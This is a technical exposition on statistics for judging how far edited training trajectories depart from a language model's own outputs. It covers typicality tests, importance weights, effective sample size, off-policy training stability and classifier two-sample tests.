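Text can be too probable as well as too improbable, so one remedy is to flag scores far from zero in either direction. The texts that pass form what information theorists call the typical set. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) extend this idea to language models in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proving that as a text from a model grows longer, its average NLL converges to the average entropy along that text, so its average centred score converges to zero. They call a text under-typical if its NLL is too high and over-typical if its NLL is too low.

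The same idea is common in work on image models, where researchers found that likelihood could mislead them when they tried to recognise inputs unlike the training data. For data from a source μ, the average log-likelihood under a model π is $-H(\mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) points out that a source with low enough entropy can therefore get a higher average than the model's own data, even if the model is perfect. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) similarly finds in experiments that high likelihood tends to reflect how concentrated a source is, not whether its content resembles the training data.

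*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) illustrates the problem with a simple model of images as Gaussian noise. A uniformly grey image has the highest density under this model, but the model's samples never look uniformly grey. *SCOPED* (2025) applies typicality to single inputs and sets the threshold from data known to be genuine.

Mudireddy and colleagues found that texts sampled from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy. A magazine article and a text by ChatGPT were several standard deviations under-typical for Llama. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations over-typical, which they attribute to memorisation. The *Alice* excerpt had an average entropy of only 0.11 bits per token, but Llama would almost never reproduce it by sampling. Even at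 a probability of 99% per token, a sample is expected to depart from the original after about 100 tokens. A one-sided test would pass both excerpts as exceptionally good matches.

Typicality also doesn't guarantee quality. Some of the very long texts from Llama were repetitive or ungrammatical but still had the expected NLL.

Zero is the right centre for a two-sided test only if the sampler and the scorer use the same distribution. Mudireddy and colleagues made sure of this by sampling from the hundred most likely tokens and computing the entropy over the same hundred. In Bao and colleagues' results, however, machine passages typically had a $z$ of around 3 and human passages were close to 0. A consistent average of 3 can't come from temperature-1 samples scored under the distribution that produced them, so the sampler must have favoured likely tokens. A two-sided test centred on zero would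 have rejected the models' own text and accepted the human text.

A developer can avoid this mistake by ranking the edited text's $z$ among the $z$ values of real rollouts, as with raw NLL, instead of comparing it with zero. Doubling the share of rollouts at least as extreme in the same direction gives a two-sided P-value. Detecting small differences takes a lot of text. With the example's variance of 0.5 per token, separating averages of 0.067 and 0.012 by three standard deviations would take about 1,500 tokens.

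The near-zero scores of human passages point to a weakness that a two-sided test does not fix. When the divergence equals the entropy gap, the two cancel and foreign text has an average score of exactly zero. This happens at the four-token position if an editor writes the first token 37% of the time and the second 63% of the time. The editor's KL divergence from the policy is 0.29 nats per token, which is large, but no test of the average centred score can detect it when the scorer samples at temperature 1. The result that entropy is the best correction doesn't help, because the signal in the numerator is zero.

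Human text can come close to this balance under a base model, which was trained to predict human text. If the model's uncertainty is accurate on average, the average surprisal of human tokens will be close to the model's average entropy. The magazine article's much worse score may still be consistent with this, because the text was long and a small average shortfall per token could add up to several standard deviations. Restricting the distribution to a hundred tokens also lowers the entropy, while any token outside the hundred still counts as very improbable.

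### A few outlying tokens

The average and spread of token scores together can reveal more than the average alone. The editor in the last example never writes the third or fourth token, which the policy writes 10% of the time, so its text lacks the low scores that genuine text should contain.

Foreign text usually has the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers supplied with several datasets to models' own answers to the same problems. Most tokens had similar scores in both, and a small number of tokens with very low scores accounted for the difference in the totals. The models were Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the data included programming problems. Their explanation is that grammar determines most of the words in a text, while differences of style appear in a few places, such as conjunctions and transitions.

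The self-distillation figures are consistent with this. Only 2.26% of those tokens scored −5 or lower, but they contribute at least 0.0226 × 5 = 0.113 nats, which accounts for the entire shortfall, so the other 98% average zero or slightly above.

Clipping weakens the signal because it limits the scores of the tokens that carry it. Suppose five of the 20 edited tokens in the example scored −10.2 each and the other 15 scored −0.2 each, for the same total of −54. Clipping at −5 would change the total to −28. A larger clipping bound $B$ preserves more of the signal but weakens the guarantee against false alarms.

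Counting outliers can miss an edit whose tokens all score moderately low. In the original version of the example, all 20 edited tokens score −2.7, so a threshold of −3 would flag none of them. The finding about outliers comes from answers written entirely by another source, so it may not apply to a sentence that an editor has carefully worded to sound like the policy. When the edited span is known, summing its scores detects both a few very low scores and many moderately low ones.

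### The score depends on the context

Each centred score is conditioned on the preceding text, so it measures how well a token fits its context, not whether the policy would have reached that context. Centring can therefore hide a drop in the likelihood of the text after an edit. In the earlier example, the average log-probability of the 30 tokens after the new sentence fell from −0.3 to −1.0 nats, adding 21 nats to the gap. If the contradiction also raised the policy's entropy to 1.0 nats at those positions, their centred scores would average zero. Comparing the continuation's log-probability after the old and new sentences would still show the 21-nat drop, so centring should supplement that comparison, not replace it.

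Hiding the prompt from a detector can also make centred scores less reliable. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, tested detectors on text from OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct without showing them the prompts. One detector was a version of Fast-DetectGPT whose correction is the cross-entropy between two other models instead of the entropy of one. When OLMo wrote under an instruction instead of continuing a passage, this correction shrank while the NLL stayed about the same, so the machine text's scores fell towards those of human text and detection became much worse.

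A developer who is editing a trajectory has the policy and the prompt, so the score can use both. But a chat template may drop the system prompt or earlier reasoning, which leaves the context incomplete. Adding the entropy does not correct for this, because the model computes the entropy from the same incomplete context.

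## Importance weights and effective sample size

Likelihood and centred scores use only the policy's probabilities. An importance weight also uses the editor's. For a single token, it is the ratio

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid h_t)}.$$

A weight of 1 means that the policy and the editor were equally likely to write the token, and a weight below 1 means that the editor was more likely to write it. The weight of a turn (everything the model writes between two outside replies) or of a whole trajectory is the product of its token weights, so the logarithms add:

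$$\log w(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\log \pi(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \mu(y_t \mid h_t)\big).$$

User and tool text cancels out, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever took it.

### What the weight corrects

Suppose a developer has texts from μ but wants to know the average of some quantity $f$, such as a test score, over texts from π. Multiplying by the weight converts one average into the other:

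$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w f].$$

The policy's probabilities at the four-token position from earlier are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. If the editor's are 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, the weights are 3, 1, 0.27 and 0.10. If only the first token leads to a passing test, 20% of the editor's samples pass, and weighting them gives 0.20 × 3 = 0.60, which is the policy's pass rate. Setting $f = 1$ shows that the weights must average 1 over the editor's samples.

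Importance weighting only works if the editor has some chance of writing anything the policy might write. If the policy opens half its solutions with "Let" and the editor opens all of them with "First", no weighting of the editor's solutions can recover the ones that open with "Let".

A token's importance weight doesn't correct for how often the policy would have reached that point in the text. That correction requires the weights of all the earlier tokens. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He et al., 2026) notes that reweighting individual tokens therefore doesn't make a demonstration an on-policy trajectory.

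Full importance weighting would defeat the purpose of ordinary SFT. The gradient of $\log \pi$ averages zero over the policy's own samples, so training on the editor's text with exact importance weights would, on average, leave the policy unchanged. The correction makes sense when there is also a reward, and Zhao and colleagues accordingly treat SFT as maximising a reward such as correctness. For a developer who edits text to change the policy, the weight is more useful as a measure of how far the edited text lies from the policy's distribution.

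In an edited trajectory, the kept prefix has a weight of 1, because the policy wrote it. A continuation that the policy regenerated after the edit also has a weight of 1. If the editor kept the original continuation, its weight is

$$\frac{\pi(c \mid a, e_{\text{new}})}{\pi(c \mid a, e_{\text{old}})} = e^{-\Delta_c},$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the drop in log-probability that the section on likelihood introduced. The 21-nat drop in that section corresponds to a weight of $e^{-21}$. These values assume that the developer edits rollouts regardless of what they contain. A developer who edits only rollouts with false claims is starting from a selected group, so even the kept prefix no longer has a weight of exactly 1.

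### When the editor's probabilities are unknown

The denominator is easy to compute when the editor is the policy under a different prompt. The developer scores the new text twice, once with the editing prompt as context and once with the training example's context. Scoring is nearly as easy when the editor is an open model, but that model may split text into different tokens than the policy does, and then only the probabilities of whole spans are comparable.

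Importance weights are harder to compute for other editors. A commercial interface may not return probabilities, and hidden reasoning causes the same difficulty as it does for likelihood scores. Choosing the best of several drafts also changes the distribution, because the published text then depends on both the editor and the selection rule.

A human editor doesn't provide probabilities for their edits. A developer could train a model on many edits by the same person and use its probabilities as a substitute, but any error in them would directly affect the importance weight. Over 20 tokens, an average error of 0.5 nats per token would change the weight by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

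### Setting the denominator to 1

Some recent work on SFT sidesteps the problem. Zhao and colleagues combine the policy's own solutions, rewritten solutions and expert solutions, and define a weight with the probability under this mixture as the denominator. They then approximate the denominator as 1, which they describe as common practice. The weight becomes

$$w_t \approx \pi(y_t \mid h_t), \qquad \log w_t \approx -\ell_t.$$

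This is the policy's probability of the token, so it adds no information to the likelihood. The approximation is exact only if the editor was certain to write that token.

In the bug-fixing example, if the editor's log-probability averages −1.0 nats per edited token and the policy's averages −3.0, the log-weight of the 20-token sentence is 20 × (−3.0 + 1.0) = −40.

| Quantity | Editor's probabilities known | Denominator set to 1 |
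|---|---|---|
| Weight of the edited sentence | $e^{-40}$ | $e^{-60}$ |
| Geometric mean per edited token | 0.135 | 0.05 |
| Weight of the whole trajectory | $e^{-40}$ | $e^{-354}$ |
| Geometric mean per token, whole trajectory | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| The same for a typical genuine rollout | 1 | 0.74 |

A genuine rollout has a true weight of 1, however unpredictable its subject is. Setting the denominator to 1 lowers the weight whenever the policy has several reasonable options. If the policy and the editor both pick the test user's name from the hundred names mentioned earlier, the true weight is 1, but the approximate weight is 0.01. Zhao and colleagues describe their training as unbiased, which would require using the real denominator.

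The approximate weight still changes training. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su et al., 2025) analyses Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's SFT loss by $\pi$, the policy's current probability of that token. Ordinary SFT pushes up the target token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) with a strength of $1 - \pi$, while DFT does so with a strength of $\pi(1 - \pi)$. In the example, SFT pushes a typical edited token with a strength of 0.95 and a kept token with 0.26, whereas the DFT strengths are 0.05 and 0.19. DFT therefore trains least on the new sentence, which the developer made the edit to teach.

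Li and colleagues explain why this may be good or bad. A token may be improbable because the policy is uncertain and the token is informative, or because the policy correctly assigns high probability to another token. A weight that depends only on the token's probability can't distinguish these cases.

Zhu, Su and colleagues also report mixed results. After training on 10,000 mathematics examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.8% with DFT and 16.7% with SFT, up from 12.6% before training. After training on 10,000 medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 29.2% with DFT and 33.4% with SFT, compared with 31.4% before training. With 100,000 medical questions, DFT again did better than SFT, averaging 38.1% compared with 35.7%. Discounting improbable tokens therefore does not reliably prevent harm.

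### Effective sample size

Weights can be correct on average and still be useless in practice, because a few of them may dominate. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted samples that $N$ unequally weighted ones are worth:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) is $N$, the number of texts, when all the weights are equal, and close to 1 when one weight is much larger than all the others combined. Suppose 99 of 100 texts have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50. The weights sum to 99.5 and their squares to 2,524.75, so the ESS is 9,900.25 / 2,524.75 = 3.9. One text carries about half of the total weight, even though the average weight, 0.995, looks fine.

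*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the ESS because it approximates the noise in a weighted gradient. If the weights and gradients are only weakly correlated, the variance of the weighted average is about $1/\mathrm{ESS}$ times the variance of a single sample's gradient, instead of $1/N$ times.

The ESS is also related to the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the weights spread around 1:

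$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(w-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2] - 1.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the ESS formula by $N^2$ turns the sums into averages. For a large sample,

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N} \approx \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2]} = \frac{1}{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \mu)}.$$

For the four-token editor above, $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2]$ is 2.12, so the divergence is 1.12 and 100 samples are worth about 47.

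ESS measures only how unequal the weights are, so it can be high even when the texts are far from the policy. If 100 edited sentences all have a weight of $e^{-40}$, their ESS is 100. The editor who always writes "First" also gets the maximum ESS, since every weight is 0.5. The average weight should be 1, but it is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ for the edited sentences and 0.5 for the openings, because the editor never writes the openings that hold the other half of the policy's probability. Developers should report the average weight alongside the ESS.

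The ESS is even less informative when the denominator is set to 1. In the bug-fixing example, the total log-probability of genuine 1,000-token rollouts has a standard deviation of 22 nats, so the most probable rollout in a batch of 100 would usually outweigh all the others combined, giving an ESS close to 1. The correct ESS is 100, because the true weights are all 1.

### Why long texts have extreme weights

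Small differences per token multiply into large ones over a trajectory. Suppose that, over the editor's samples, the token log-weights are independent with variance $s^2$. Their sum over $n$ tokens is then roughly normal with variance $ns^2$, so the weight itself is log-normal. Its average must be 1, which forces the mean log-weight to be $-ns^2/2$. The average squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2] = \exp\!\big(2(-ns^2/2) + 2ns^2\big) = e^{ns^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N} \approx e^{-ns^2}.$$

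Let $s$ be 0.1, meaning that the two distributions typically differ by about 10% on each token. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per token, but the ESS falls quickly:

| Length in tokens | ESS as a share of the sample |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% |

At 1,000 tokens, 100,000 texts would have an ESS of about five. Real token weights are neither independent nor exactly log-normal, so the table shows how the ESS shrinks but doesn't predict its value for a given dataset. A measured ESS is too high when the sample misses the rare texts with very large weights.

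Huang and colleagues' settings are consistent with ESS share falling as trajectories get longer. They set the normal share for fresh rollouts to 1.0 for mathematics answers of up to 2,048 tokens and 0.55 for tool-using trajectories of up to 12,288 tokens. The share can be below 1 even for fresh rollouts because of the mismatch between sampling and training software. The tasks also differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap.

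The geometric mean of the token weights, $w^{1/n}$, which the reinforcement-learning method Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses, removes most of the dependence on length. But multiplying by the geometric mean no longer converts an average over μ into an average over π. The geometric mean also dilutes the effect of short edits, as perplexity does.

### Clipped fractions, second moments and KL estimates

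Reinforcement-learning systems often monitor token weights instead. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method, gives each rollout an advantage, which is its reward relative to other rollouts on the same prompt. GRPO usually clips token weights at 0.8 and 1.2, so it stops raising a token's probability once the weight rises above 1.2 in a rollout with a positive advantage, and stops lowering it once the weight falls below 0.8 in a rollout with a negative advantage. The clipped fraction is the share of tokens where either happens.

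Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, propose the average squared log-weight as an alternative:

$$M_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\log w_t)^2.$$

The paper calls $M_2$ the second moment of the importance weights, but it is not the $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2]$ in the ESS formula. The paper also proves that the chi-squared divergence is at most $R^2 M_2$ if every weight lies between $1/R$ and $R$.

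The usual sample estimate of the per-token KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$ is the average of $-\log w_t$ over the editor's tokens. Individual terms can be negative, so large deviations can cancel in a small sample. For example, two tokens with weights of 10 and 0.1 give an estimate of zero but an $M_2$ of 5.3. Zheng and colleagues prefer $M_2$ for this reason.

If every edited token in the bug-fixing example has a log-weight of exactly −2.0, the measures come out as follows:

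| Measure | Edited sentence | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with weights outside 0.8 to 1.2 | 100% | 2% |
| Tokens that GRPO would clip, positive advantage | 0% | 0% |
| KL estimate, nats per token | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| $M_2$ | 4.0 | 0.08 |

The clipped fraction does not detect this edit at all, because GRPO allows a rollout with a positive advantage to raise the probability of an unlikely token. The bound on the chi-squared divergence is not useful either, because it requires $R$ to be at least 7.4, which makes the limit for the edited sentence 218.

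The measures also treat nearly impossible text differently. If 50 texts have a weight of 1 and another 50 have a weight of $e^{-40}$, the ESS is 50, as if the low-weight texts were absent, and raising their weights to $e^{-10}$ would barely change it. The KL estimate and $M_2$ keep growing as the weights shrink, and both become infinite if truncated sampling gives a token a probability of zero. This difference matters for SFT because it produces the largest gradients on the unlikely tokens that barely affect the ESS.

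### Do these statistics predict unstable training?

The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning on stale rollouts, which are rollouts generated by an earlier checkpoint of the policy. Developers use them because generating long rollouts is slow, and training can continue while new ones are generated. The earlier checkpoint corresponds to the editor distribution, and its probabilities are known.

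Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with rollouts up to 10 updates old. They capped each whole-answer weight at 8, which delayed collapse longer than the other ways they tried to limit the weights. The ESS declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current one then spiked, and accuracy fell sharply. A smaller model showed the same pattern on grade-school mathematics.

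They then used the ESS to control training. Their method multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the ESS share to its normal value, so a fall to a quarter of normal halves the step. It also changes the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from rewards. With rollouts up to 10 updates old, the trained model scored 71.6% on 500 mathematics problems, close to the 72.0% it scored with fresh rollouts. Each change improved stability by itself. These results are better evidence than the timing alone, because the ESS and the KL divergence both depend on the same log-ratios and would tend to worsen together.

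ESS alone is an incomplete guide to training. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a run with a learning rate ten times lower was also more stable and had ESS levels similar to their method's, but it learned more slowly and finished with lower accuracy. They show the warning pattern in selected runs but don't report how often training recovers after the ESS falls.

Zheng and colleagues tested much older data. They stored rollouts and trained on each one once, at least 256 updates later. Across six models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, GRPO's average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 2.6 to 10.6 percentage points lower with stale data than with fresh data. On the largest model, stale data raised the clipped fraction from 0.05% to 1.22% and lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 47.0%.

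A high clipped fraction does not necessarily mean that the data is harmful. When Zheng and colleagues removed clipping, which made the clipped fraction zero by construction, training on the same stale data initially did much better, sometimes matching fresh data, before it collapsed. Part of the earlier shortfall in performance therefore came from clipping, which tended to affect tokens at high-entropy positions, where the choice of word influences how the reasoning proceeds.

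The paper's own method masks the tokens with the largest squared log-weights until $M_2$ falls to 0.04. The largest model scored 52.6% when trained this way on stale data, and each of the six models either beat GRPO trained on fresh data or came within 0.5 points of it. Accuracy was similar over a wide range of thresholds, but training collapsed when the threshold was very high.

That threshold did not work when Huang and colleagues applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rollouts at most 12 updates old. The method sometimes masked nearly every token before training collapsed. They suspect that their mixture of older and newer rollouts spread the weights more widely. They had also deliberately chosen hardware on which sampling and training probabilities disagree more. A threshold from one training system may therefore fail in another, even on much fresher data.

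Counting updates is a poor substitute for measuring the distance. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models with the sampler refreshed every 8, 16 or 32 updates and with four learning rates. In these runs, whether training collapsed at a given refresh interval depended on the learning rate. Training was stable when the product of the two was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more.

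Training could also collapse late. With an interval of 32, a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ led to collapse after 320 updates, while training at $8 \times 10^{-8}$ was still stable after about 1,400. Several runs improved before they collapsed, so early improvement did not guarantee stability. Most settings had only one run, but three repeats of the 3-billion-parameter model at an interval of 32 collapsed at the same times.

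Only a small share of tokens may be responsible for the failures of off-policy training. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested as the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16, even though its acceptance test passed 80 to 95% of tokens as effectively on-policy. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to tokens with low weights and negative advantages. The current policy already assigns these tokens less probability than the old one did, and training lowers it further.

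### From stale rollouts to edited text

None of these experiments used edited trajectories, which differ from stale rollouts in ways that limit the comparison. A local edit introduces large differences from the policy at a few tokens, instead of the small differences found almost everywhere in stale text. An $M_2$ of 0.04 corresponds to a typical log-weight of ±0.2, while the edited tokens in the example have log-weights of −2.0.

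How much a low ESS matters depends on the training method. Importance-weighted reinforcement learning multiplies each gradient by its weight, so very large weights are dangerous and tiny ones have little effect. Ordinary SFT doesn't apply these weights, so a low ESS is a poor guide to the noise in its gradients. It gives every target token the same coefficient and pushes hardest on the improbable ones. SFT on approved text also has no negative advantages, so the kind of collapse that *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* describes shouldn't occur in the same way.

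Unlike training on a fixed set of edited texts, reinforcement learning also creates a feedback loop, because a policy damaged by one update generates the rollouts for later ones. These studies mostly measured accuracy on the kind of task being trained, so they provide little evidence about whether a model loses other abilities or behaves inconsistently.

The ESS results apply most directly when a developer adds edited trajectories to reinforcement learning and weights them by π/μ. The developer then needs the editor's real probabilities, and should check the average weight and the ESS before training. For plain SFT, the span's log-weight is still a useful measure of distance if the developer can compute the editor model's probabilities. Human edits come without such probabilities, so the developer has to use either the policy's likelihood or a classifier trained to tell edited text from rollouts.

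## Detectors: trained classifiers and the policy's own judgement

A detector predicts whether a text is an unedited rollout. It can be a trained classifier or the policy itself, prompted to make the prediction. It needs only examples, not the editor's probabilities. If a detector can separate edited trajectories from rollouts, the two sets come from different distributions, and its accuracy gives a lower bound on how different they are.

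### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to build one from any classifier. A developer labels equal numbers of rollouts and edited trajectories, trains a classifier on some of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy over $n$ test texts averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 200 test texts the standard deviation is 0.035, so an accuracy of 0.60 is 2.8 standard deviations above chance. An accuracy that high would occur by luck about once in 400 tests.

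Small test sets miss real differences. If the classifier's true accuracy is $0.5 + \epsilon$, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate probability of a significant result at level $\alpha$ as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a true accuracy of 0.60 and a 5% level, that probability is 89% with 200 test texts but only 41% with 50.

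Lopez-Paz and Oquab shuffle all the examples before splitting them into training and test sets, which is risky for edited trajectories because many of them are near-copies of one another. In the bug-fixing example, the edited trajectory shares 980 of its 1,000 tokens with the original. If the original is in the training set and the edited version is in the test set, a classifier that memorises texts will match the two and label the edited version a rollout, which can push accuracy below 0.5. Accuracy can also be too high if some tasks have mostly edited trajectories, because the classifier can learn to recognise those tasks without learning anything about the edits. Holding out whole tasks prevents both errors.

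Trajectories on the same task are also not independent, so the coin-flip calculation overstates the evidence. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) mentions a permutation test as an alternative to the normal approximation. For edited trajectories, a developer could keep the trained classifier, shuffle the labels within each held-out task many times, and count how often accuracy on the shuffled labels is at least as high as on the real ones.

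Accuracy also discards information, because a prediction of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead. Its test approximates the likelihood-ratio test, so it should avoid this loss in large samples.

The two samples should cover the same tasks, because otherwise the classifier may detect the difference in tasks. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) corrects for this by weighting each example in one sample by how common its context is in the other. This requires a good estimate of the weights, so it is easier to sample rollouts on the tasks the editor worked on.

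A developer can compare edited trajectories with the originals or with fresh rollouts. Comparing them with the originals isolates the effect of the edit, while comparing them with fresh rollouts also includes the effect of choosing which trajectories to edit, such as only those with false claims.

### What the accuracy measures

Let μ stand for the distribution of whole edited trajectories, and let $f(\tau)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to τ being a rollout. With equal numbers of each kind, the expected log loss at τ is

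$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi(\tau)\log f(\tau) + \mu(\tau)\log(1 - f(\tau))\big].$$

It is lowest where $\pi(\tau)/f(\tau) = \mu(\tau)/(1-f(\tau))$, so the ideal classifier is

$$f^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi(\tau) + \mu(\tau)}, \qquad \log\frac{f^*(\tau)}{1 - f^*(\tau)} = \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)} = \log w(\tau).$$

The classifier's log-odds are the log importance weight, and the developer gets them without knowing the editor's probabilities. A real classifier only estimates this weight, and does so badly when the weight is extreme. The edited sentence in the example has a log-weight of −40, or odds of about 1 in $2 \times 10^{17}$, and a training set of a few thousand texts is far too small to establish such odds. Once a flexible classifier completely separates its training examples, further training keeps pushing the log-odds further from zero, so their size depends partly on when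 the developer stops training.

The accuracy is more robust. Let $A$ be the set of texts that the classifier calls rollouts. Balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on rollouts and its accuracy on edited trajectories, is

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi(A) + 1 - \mu(A)\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(A) - \mu(A) = 2a - 1.$$

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of texts:

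$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \mu) = \max_{A}\,\lvert \pi(A) - \mu(A)\rvert = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\tau \lvert \pi(\tau) - \mu(\tau)\rvert.$$

Since $A$ is one such set, the distance is at least $2a - 1$. A balanced accuracy of 0.80 implies a distance of at least 0.6, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This lower bound holds if 0.80 is the classifier's true accuracy. If 0.80 is an estimate from 200 independent test texts, sampling error reduces the bound to about 0.51 at 95% confidence.

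The ideal classifier reaches the limit exactly, with an accuracy of $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. Three editors from earlier sections illustrate what it can detect:

| Editor | Total variation distance | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Opens every solution with "First", where the policy opens half with "Let" | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Writes the four tokens with probabilities 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
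| Writes the first token 37% of the time and the second 63% | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Scores for single texts do not detect the first editor, and average centred scores do not detect the last. A classifier can detect both because it learns from examples how often each opening or token appears in the editor's text.

The distance also grows with length. The earlier table of effective sample sizes assumed that token log-weights have a standard deviation of $s = 0.1$. Under the same assumptions, the ideal classifier's accuracy on a text of $n$ tokens is $\Phi(s\sqrt{n}/2)$, which is 59% for 20 tokens, 69% for 100 and 94% for 1,000. The per-token difference is the same at every length, so high accuracy on long trajectories may reflect a very slight difference in style. Accuracies are comparable only between texts of similar length.

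### Classifiers that identify the author

Off-model text is easy to detect. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of several models to the same prompts. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 responses per model to predict which model wrote a response, then tested it on the rest. The classifier was 97.1% accurate across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, where chance is 20%. Accuracy was at least 97% for every pair of these models.

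Related models were harder to tell apart. A classifier distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, where chance is 25%. The hardest pair was the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, at 63.1%, which by the formula above puts the distance between them at 0.26 or more. But the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were separated with 96.8% accuracy, almost as high as for models from different companies. Post-training can therefore change a model's style a lot, which is a reason to compare edited text with rollouts from the exact checkpoint.

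Sun and colleagues also altered the text to locate the signal. The table gives results for the five commercial models, and each row uses a newly trained classifier.

| Text the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters only, in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting marks only, with all other text blanked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
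| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice alone provides most of the signal, much of it through words used for transitions and emphasis. GPT-4o tends to write "certainly" and "overall", and Claude tends to write "based on". Using centred scores, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a few words of this kind accounted for most of the gap between sources. The results for paraphrases and summaries suggest that the models also differ in what they mention.

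The lower limit can be far below the real distance. In the same study, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which sampling method had produced a response from Llama 3.1 8B. The best accuracy for any pair of methods was 59.6%, for greedy decoding against temperature sampling, which implies a distance of at least 0.19. The real distance must be far larger, because greedy decoding gives one response per prompt and random sampling will almost never reproduce a long response word for word. The classifier was given only the words, but anyone with the model's probabilities could recognise greedy text, because every token is the most likely one. An accuracy near 50% may therefore mean that the distributions are close, or only that the classifier lacks the right information. Giving it each token's log-probability and entropy under the policy should help it detect differences of this kind.

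These experiments classified whole responses, while an edit may be one sentence. The classifier reached around 50% accuracy from the first token alone for both the commercial and the instruction-tuned models, but a response's first words are unusually distinctive, and an edited sentence in the middle of a summary doesn't include them. For short edits, a developer would do better to train the classifier on the edited span and its immediate context, paired with text that the policy wrote at the same point.

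### Shortcuts, and why detection does not show harm

A classifier uses whatever separates its training examples. Suppose a developer edits failed runs so that they all end in passing tests, while only 60% of the policy's own rollouts do. A classifier that labels every successful trajectory as edited is right about all the edited ones and 40% of the rollouts, so it reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.70 without learning anything about the wording. It can also use length if editors tend to add explanations, or formatting if they prefer bullet points.

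The formula still holds in these cases, because a difference in success rate or length is a real difference between the distributions. But such a difference doesn't show that the wording of the new sentences is unlike the policy's own. Training a second classifier on the suspected shortcut alone helps to separate the effect of the shortcut from that of the wording. If the full classifier reaches 0.80 and one that receives only the length and the test outcome reaches 0.78, the wording has contributed little. Sun and colleagues instead asked four instruction-tuned models for short answers or for plain text. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% with short answers and to 91.4% with plain text, so length and formatting were not the main signals there.

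Some shortcuts don't exist in the training data. If the editing software saves files with different spacing that the chat template later removes, a classifier that reads the saved files will detect a difference that the trained model never receives. The classifier should read the same tokens that the developer will train on.

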